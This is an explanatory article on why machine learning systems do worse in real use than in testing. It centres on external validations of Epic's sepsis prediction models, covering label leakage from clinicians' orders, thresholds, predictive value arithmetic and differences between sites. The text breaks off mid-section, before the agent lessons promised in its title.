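# Why machine learning systems do worse in the field than in the lab: clinical and industrial precedents, and what they teach about language-model agents

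## What the gap is and how it is measured

Machine learning systems derive their rules from recorded examples, and developers test those rules on further examples before release. Systems often do worse in actual use. The lab-to-field gap is the difference between how a system performs in these tests and how it performs, or what it achieves, in actual use. Medicine has the best-documented cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a model used at hundreds of US hospitals to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) scored far lower when outsiders tested it than its vendor had reported. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that an accurate eye-screening system in Thailand needed better images than clinics could reliably supply.

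### Prediction models and agents

A prediction model does one fixed task, such as estimating a patient's risk of sepsis from recorded data. Its developers start with past cases, each of which has predictors (such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results) and a label, the recorded answer used to score the prediction. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a regression equation that uses eight predictors to estimate a heart-attack patient's probability of dying within 30 days. The equation was fitted to data from 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died within that period.

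Sepsis is harder to label than death. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has no single gold-standard definition. Researchers have to construct the label from the patient's record. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted a patient as septic if a standard score of organ dysfunction worsened by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if clinicians had ordered a culture of some body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on what clinicians did, and a patient whose infection nobody suspected does not count as a case.

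A hospital needs to turn the model's numerical output into a decision, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the number triggers an alert. That choice depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) aimed for their model to catch 90% of infants with obstructed kidneys because they considered a missed case particularly harmful.

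An agent is a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent asked to arrange a follow-up appointment might search the patient's record, check the clinic's calendar, book a slot and write to the patient. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of steps, tool calls and results. Different trajectories can succeed at the same task, so there is often no single recorded answer to compare them with, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the run succeeded. The test covers more than the model, because the prompt, tools, data access, permissions and surrounding software also affect what happens. Together with the model version, these make up the deployed configuration.

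### What the scores measure

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the test's threshold, because lowering it catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high in fields with strong predictors, while 0.6 might be high in fields where prediction is harder.

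AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, though a patient whose real risk was 40% would now appear to be at 20%. Detecting that kind of error requires checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On 38,642 further patients, the heart-attack model had a respectable AUROC of 0.81, but its predictions above about 20% were too high. Riley and colleagues do not think this ruins the model, since doctors would probably treat high-risk and very-high-risk patients alike. Calibration was also very good between 5% and 10%, where differences in predicted risk are more likely to affect clinical decisions.

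Staff who answer alerts care most about positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on prevalence, the share of true cases among everyone tested:

PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. If a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 without the disease, so its PPV is 80/170, or 47%. If only 10 have the disease, the same model flags 8 of them and 99 of the other 990, and its PPV drops to 8/107, or about 7%. The drop could be larger in practice, because this calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, and they can also shift when the mix of patients changes.

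Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe how this can mislead developers. Some models detect structural heart disease from electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. The labels come from echocardiograms, which cost about twenty times as much and which doctors order for far fewer patients. Developers can therefore compute a PPV only among patients who had both tests. The model could most help patients who had only the electrocardiogram, but disease prevalence differs among them, so the PPV from the test data may not apply to them.

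Measured performance also depends on whether patients or predictions are counted. The sepsis model that Wong and colleagues studied produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same model in both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Counting every prediction separately gave 0.62 and 4%. Studies usually report the per-patient figure, which measures whether the model ever singled out the right patients, but a nurse looking at a single score needs to know how far to trust that score.

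### A ladder of evidence

**Internal validation** means testing a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data, to detect whether it has overfitted by matching accidental quirks of its training cases. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the effect of overfitting can be, using records from a trial with 20,207 trauma patients. Its models predicted death from four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise. A model built on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815. Models built on small samples, and scored on those same samples, had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1.

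Held-out data corrects for this, and so does resampling, in which researchers rebuild the model on many redrawn versions of the dataset. Neither reveals an error that the whole dataset shares. A model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes that a random split can leave the same artefact in both the training and test data, so the model passes the test by relying on that artefact.

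**External validation** means testing the finished model, without refitting it, on data from a place, time or population not used to build it. This exposes the model to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Performance can drop sharply even when a model still ranks patients better than chance. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that could identify 90% of deaths in its held-out data by flagging 37 of every 100 patients. To identify the same share in an outside database, it had to flag 75 of every 100, which its developers considered impractical.

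A good external validation result still describes performance in only one setting. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls a single such study "only a snapshot". Published validations probably also make models look better than they are. Collins and colleagues suspect that the external validations that reach print are mostly favourable, and note that developers have little reason to publish poor results.

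**Local validation** is external validation done at the site that intends to use the model, on its own cases. A hospital needs it to know how well the model works on its patients, and Collins and colleagues want a separate validation for every population where someone intends to use a model. Local validation is easiest to do with archived records, but these may differ from what the live system will receive, and they don't show whether a score would have arrived in time.

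**Silent testing** closes part of that distance. The system runs on live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. The kidney model, for example, had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of its original data. When Kwong and colleagues ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and re-saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team had found that fix by studying the failed cases, so a second silent trial, on 711 kidneys, is more convincing evidence. In that trial the retrained model reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92, though it still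 wrongly flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site established to be true. Silent trials also cannot, by design, show how people will respond to the system.

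**A randomized trial** can show whether using a system changes results. Researchers assign patients, clinicians or whole wards by chance to work with or without the system and compare the results. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of using the system. Trials are expensive, and a positive one is only as informative as the outcome it measured. Many measure a proxy that is easier to track than the result people care about, such as time to first antibiotic in place of survival. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted positive primary results in 70 of 86 trials, but this does not mean that 70 systems made patients healthier. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises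 a separate review of 39 trials, of which only a third reported how patients responded to treatment and more than half took place at a single centre.

### Three links that can break

A good score in development leads to a benefit in use only if the score holds on new cases, the model's output reaches someone who acts on it well, and the action improves the outcome.

Every type of evaluation ranked below the randomized trial mainly tests the first link. A trial that measures the final outcome has the advantage of testing all three links together, but if it finds no benefit, that result alone does not show which link failed. Finding out requires other evidence, such as records of who opened an alert and what they did next.

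The second link can fail for mundane reasons. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* describes a hospital alert system in which nurses ignored most of the alerts. When they ignored an alert, the software sent it again for the same patient, which increased the number of alerts.

The third link is the least intuitive, because it can break even when the predictions are excellent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case. A medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But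 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, and they now die sooner, as the model predicted. The difference in survival between the two groups widens, so the model's AUROC is at least as good after its introduction as before.

The same authors prove a related result about calibration, for a simplified setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it was useless for that purpose. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of death, doctors change their treatment because of it, and 30% of them still die. Then the change of treatment made no difference. If it had saved some of those patients, the model would appear to have overestimated their risk. A hospital that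 judges a model only by its predictive accuracy after installation may therefore keep a harmful one or withdraw one that is working.

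## The first Epic sepsis model and its external validation

The sepsis model that scored much lower in Michigan comes from Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that makes electronic health record software. According to the University of Michigan, 56% of US hospitals and health systems in 2021 used Epic's software, which included the model.

### The model and its spread

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalized logistic regression. A model of this type multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

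risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a predictor and each b is its weight. "Penalized" means the fitting procedure discourages large weights, which limits overfitting. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters took place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Every hospital then used the same weights.

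The model's predictors include age and other demographic facts, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Its output is a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance of sepsis. The software typically recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold that triggers an alert.

Hospitals had reason to want a sepsis model because federal agencies judge them on sepsis. Few of the many models that researchers had built ever reached a ward, but Epic's was already inside the software that doctors and nurses used all day. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* quotes the Michigan researchers, who attributed the model's spread to easy integration combined with loose federal regulation. Money may also have helped. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals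 that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a STAT News investigation that reported that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms.

Hospitals that adopted the model relied largely on Epic's own figures. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) describes one example, Saint Louis University Hospital, where an Epic report gave a positive predictive value of 16% for an alert threshold of 4 and 50% for a threshold of 40. The hospital was already running alerts while its sepsis committee collected data to check how well the model worked on the hospital's patients.

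In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) published an early test of the model at five Colorado hospitals. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. Over 8,206 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the simpler warning score that the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, the PPV was 44%. But the model's score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn the patient's first lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues suggested that the delay was partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

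### The Michigan validation of 2021

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They studied 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a billing code for sepsis and the patient had two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%, involved sepsis.

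In the external validation, the model's AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and in studies with its partners. The researchers also found that the model was poorly calibrated.

With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model would have flagged 18% of all hospitalizations, or about 7,000. It would have caught 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Specificity was 83%, and the positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. If they instead re-examined patients every time the score reached 6 or higher, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case. Of the patients without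 an alert, 95% did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

Most of the 843 patients the model flagged would have gained little from an alert, because clinicians had given them antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in that time. These 183 are 7% of all the septic patients, not 7% of those whom clinicians had missed, as some coverage said. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of the about 870 patients who did not receive timely antibiotics, or around one in five.

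### Labels from billing codes

Singh traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic had built the model. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals enter to get paid, to decide which past patients had sepsis. Singh objected that "people bill differently across services and hospitals", so the same illness can be labelled differently. The codes also leave out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. A model trained on these labels learns to treat those patients as not having sepsis, although they are the ones who most need a warning.

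The choice of label also changes how many patients count as cases, which alone can change the PPV substantially. Bennett and colleagues used any sepsis billing code and so counted 18% of stays as sepsis cases, compared with 7% in Michigan. (The wards also differed, since four of the fifteen Colorado units were intensive care units.) At Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, the PPV in a population with 18% sepsis would be about 30% instead of 12%. So a good part of the gap between Colorado's 44% and Michigan's 12% could come from the higher share of cases, even if the model ranked patients equally well in both places.

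Epic also needed an onset time for each case, and it used the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In Singh's words, the company had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The model was thus trained to predict a doctor's decision, so doctors would mostly learn what they were about to do anyway, even if its predictions were perfect.

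A clinical definition of sepsis avoids inconsistencies in billing, but patients can still meet it later than clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start them seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the consensus definition based on worsening organ function. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset an hour or two ahead would still have been late by these clinicians' standards.

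### Treatment orders as predictors

A second problem is that Epic's predictors include medications, among them antibiotics. Doctors start antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis, and the fitting procedure will tend to give it substantial weight even though the evidence comes from the doctor's suspicion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weight for an antibiotic order is 1.1. In a logistic regression, adding 1.1 to the total triples the odds. After the order, a patient with a score of 2.5 would jump to about 7 at the next update, even though the patient's body had not changed. With a threshold of 6, this would set off an alert to the doctor who had just written the order. An evaluation that measures only whether the model flagged the right patients would still count the alert as a success.

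Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the predictors contain information about the answer. Antibiotics are the clearest case, but a lactate test or a blood culture can also reveal that a clinician suspects sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that the model's data encode what clinicians already think, "perhaps unintentionally". How much of the model's accuracy comes from this leakage can't be determined from the formula alone, and measuring it requires comparing the model's scores from before and after the doctors acted.

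### Counting only early predictions

Wiens's group made that comparison in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), using 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture as signs that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Lactate was the first such order in 47% of cases. When clinicians ordered antibiotics, they did so a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

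Kamran and colleagues took the highest score from each hospitalization up to a cut-off time and calculated the AUROC from those scores. They repeated this with earlier and earlier cut-offs. The PPV and sensitivity figures use the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
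| Only scores before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from patients who had been septic for days, so it measures how well the model recognises sepsis after the fact. The second row uses the more usual test, and its result of 0.62 is close to the 0.63 reported in 2021. In the third row, the model does no better than chance. It flags one in five of the patients who will develop sepsis, and 95% of its alerts are for patients who will not.

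Removing only the scores that came after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while removing those after an order for fluids barely changed it (0.61). Doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so this is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion. Kamran and colleagues also think the use of antibiotics as a predictor may help explain an earlier finding that patients at another hospital got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model.

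Leakage does not explain the whole fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. Septic patients' records contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first suspicious order, against 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar amounts of data. The model did worse before treatment at every level of data, but the difference shrank as the amount of data grew.

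They also built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the baseline never used orders, its fall of 0.09 roughly indicates how much harder prediction becomes with earlier and thinner records. The most likely explanation for the Epic model's additional fall of 0.06 is its reliance on clinicians' behaviour. This split is approximate because two models can respond differently to missing data, and nursing scores may also reflect some suspicion of sepsis.

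Using each patient's highest score may have lowered the result further, because a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas half of the other patients stayed for 86 hours or longer. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) examined this effect with a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. AUROCs based on the highest score rose when patients without sepsis were given end points matched to the septic patients' onset times. Such an imbalance could help explain how a model scores slightly below 0.5, and it may also have lowered the 0.62 and 0.63.

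These qualifications matter for understanding why the model failed, but they matter less to a hospital that hoped for early warning. On scores from before the doctors acted, the baseline model, which did not use orders, did slightly better than the Epic model, but its AUROC of 0.51 was still close to chance. Removing the leaky predictors would therefore make the test scores more realistic, but it might not make the tool useful.

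### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study on several grounds, mainly that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it. Tuning has some support. Becker's Hospital Review mentions hospitals that reported benefits for patients after refining the model, although this took them at least a year.

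The threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, however, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have detected at most the 33% of cases it detected at 6, and probably fewer. The hospital's operations committee had chosen 6 as the alert threshold, which is within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, as reported by Kamran and colleagues.

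Epic's reply about the 183 patients is stronger. The company said clinicians recognise many septic patients on their own, and the model exists to find the others. It argued that in live use the model would likely have identified 183 people who might otherwise have been missed. Saving even a few of them through earlier treatment would be an important benefit. But staff would have received about 38 alerts for each of these patients, and the figure of 183 holds only if they had kept taking the alerts seriously. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* also quotes Epic as saying that the model identifies patients "up to 4 hours earlier" than clinicians do. This describes the best cases, and in Colorado the typical alert came hours after the first lactate test.

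The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. The researchers had criticised the spread of confidential performance documents that no outside expert had reviewed. Epic replied that its customers' administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs, and read its accuracy figures on a customer website. Both statements can be true, since giving customers access does not let outsiders check the figures. Stanford HAI's *Hospital AI Tools Aren't Well Documented* describes a review that compared the documentation of a dozen Epic models with 15 sets of expert guidelines and found it inadequate.

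Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. That study looked at patients' outcomes, which the Michigan researchers did not measure. The reduction could also reflect other changes in sepsis care at the same time, so it does not show that the model's predictions were accurate.

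Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He objected that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and is not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a vendor's accuracy figure should measure. A hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" would probably have taken it as a measure of how well the model warned of sepsis early.

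### Beyond Michigan

Both Michigan studies used data from one academic medical centre, and their periods overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Academic centres treat unusually sick patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer, which suggests that Michigan may not have been a typical site. Kamran and colleagues also had to infer recognition of sepsis from doctors' orders, and a doctor can order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis.

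*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in a very different setting, two public emergency departments in Houston where most patients were Hispanic or Black. The hospitals' operator had switched the model on in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study. By then Epic had released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. The researchers analysed all 145,885 adult visits in 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition and an alert threshold of 6.

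The model alerted on 4.9% of visits. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, its sensitivity was 14.7% and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. The sensitivity figure is arguably too high, because the calculation leaves out 1,703 septic patients who had an alert outside the six-hour window. Counting them as missed would reduce it to about 10%. Specificity was 95.3%, about the same as if alerts had been sent at random to 4.9% of patients.

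As in Michigan, the results improve when late alerts count, with sensitivity rising to about 41% and PPV to 31% over the whole hospital encounter. The median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues note that doctors could see the alerts throughout the study, and an alert might have led them to order cultures and antibiotics. Since those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, the model could have helped create some of the cases it was credited with predicting. The study covered a single health system and did not measure whether the alerts changed patient outcomes.

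Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, have since pooled the external validations published up to August 2025. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the average AUROC for Epic's sepsis model was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic responded that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. The average is close to Michigan's 0.63, but individual results vary widely. Tuttle and colleagues cite validations of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

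## Why the same model scores differently from hospital to hospital

Studies of version 1 disagree partly because researchers tested it in different ways. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues removed that source of variation by using one method at nine hospitals in the same network. They analysed more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the University of Michigan. The hospitals' AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, as listed in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), the review that put the model's average at 0.65.

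The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, had the lowest AUROCs (0.54 and 0.56). The hospital with the least sepsis, 4%, tied for the highest AUROC. The pattern is loose among the other hospitals, since the AUROC was 0.70 at one with 8.2% sepsis but only 0.66 at one with 5.2%. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients, so the model may be most useful at hospitals with milder cases.

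In 2022 Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by the ones before it. Trees can capture combinations, such as a fast heartbeat that matters more when blood pressure is low. Epic also trained this version on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and each hospital can refit the model to its own past records. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

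### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency department encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed a large referral hospital that takes complicated cases. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. All four health systems had tuned the model. Wong and colleagues used the same definition of sepsis everywhere and set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of septic patients before those patients met the definition.

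| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Median stay, days | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
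| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2's AUROCs are in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own three test sites. They are also higher than those of version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Version 1 had failed on these early scores in Michigan.

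The thresholds differ more than the AUROCs. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, and possibly far fewer. Epic recommends starting with a threshold of 25, according to Tuttle and colleagues, but that is higher than the threshold that catches 60% of septic patients at Michigan and lower than the equivalent threshold at the other three hospitals. Tuning adds to the problem because each hospital then runs a differently fitted model, so a score of 30 doesn't mean the same thing at every hospital.

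Even an untuned model can perform differently across patient groups at the same threshold. Patel and colleagues give the example of another Epic tool, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. At a threshold of 45, it had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer. Among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern US, its sensitivity was 23% and its specificity was 98% at the same threshold.

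### Why the hospital with more sepsis had the lower PPV

Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis. With everything else equal, its alerts should have been correct more often, but they were correct less often. The PPV formula shows why:

Michigan: (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 13%

MetroHealth: (0.60 × 0.018) / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.04 × 0.982) = 0.0108 / 0.0501 = 22%

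(The published figure for MetroHealth is 20%. Rounding explains the difference, since a specificity of 95.6% instead of 96% would give 20%.)

In 10,000 encounters at Michigan, the model would flag 246 of 410 septic patients and about 1,630 patients without sepsis. In the same number at MetroHealth, it would flag 108 of 180 septic patients and about 390 without sepsis. Michigan's sepsis rate was 2.3 times as high, which raises its PPV, but its false alarm rate among patients without sepsis was more than four times as high (17% against 4%), which lowers its PPV by more. Michigan's PPV would have been 39% with MetroHealth's specificity, and MetroHealth's would have been 6% with Michigan's.

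More sepsis doesn't always go with a lower PPV, however. OHSU had the most sepsis of the four systems and also the highest PPV.

### Patients, wards and laboratories

A model has more trouble ranking patients who resemble one another. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of a tuned version 2 over 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency departments see everything from sprained ankles to septic shock, while nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings.

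The choice of encounters matters for the same reason. The AUROC was 0.89 over whole encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis.

AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen non-septic one, so adding non-septic patients who are easy to identify raises it. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.75 when the non-septic group is 1,000 admitted patients. If the group also includes 2,000 people with minor complaints, and the model scores a septic patient above one of them 98% of the time, the AUROC rises to (1,000 × 0.75 + 2,000 × 0.98) / 3,000 ≈ 0.90, although the model ranks the admitted patients no better than before.

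Such visits probably explain part of the high AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours. They cannot explain the high PPVs, because a patient who never triggers an alert adds neither a true alert nor a false one. Either the septic patients at those two systems stood out more from other ill patients, or the tuned model was better at telling them apart.

One likely reason is that patients develop sepsis in different places. Some arrive with it, while others develop it after days in hospital, often on top of surgery or cancer treatment. Wong and colleagues think version 2 detects sepsis more easily in the first group, which fits its better results at Emory and MetroHealth. But there is also less time to warn clinicians about these patients. The median alert came 1.9 hours before sepsis at Emory, which had the higher AUROC, and 7.3 hours before it at Michigan.

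The usual signs of sepsis are also more informative in some services than in others within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services and found that 95.1% of the recorded variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, against 37.7% in intensive care. These percentages also depend on how many patients each service had. Lactate was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis in all nine services. Machine learning models maintained their performance across services better than scores based on fixed rules did.

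A model's AUROC falls when the patients are more alike. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, describes 104 models for heart disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external validation. By the paper's estimate, about a third of the fall came from more uniform patients. A high rate of disease does not in itself lower the AUROC. The paper also describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model did better at the cancer centres.

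Laboratory routines also affect the results. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit until the patient has a complete blood count, because the scores are too erratic without one. Some patients meet the definition of sepsis within that hour and before the blood count is back, so they never get a usable warning. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. A hospital could narrow that gap by drawing and processing blood faster, without changing the model.

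Staff may also record the same fact differently. In another study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the share of patients with a record of hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician had examined them. Some clinicians asked about it more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted. More careful measurement can make predictions worse if the model was fitted to rough data.

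### Counting patients or counting alerts

Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction on the same stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where the model was running silently.

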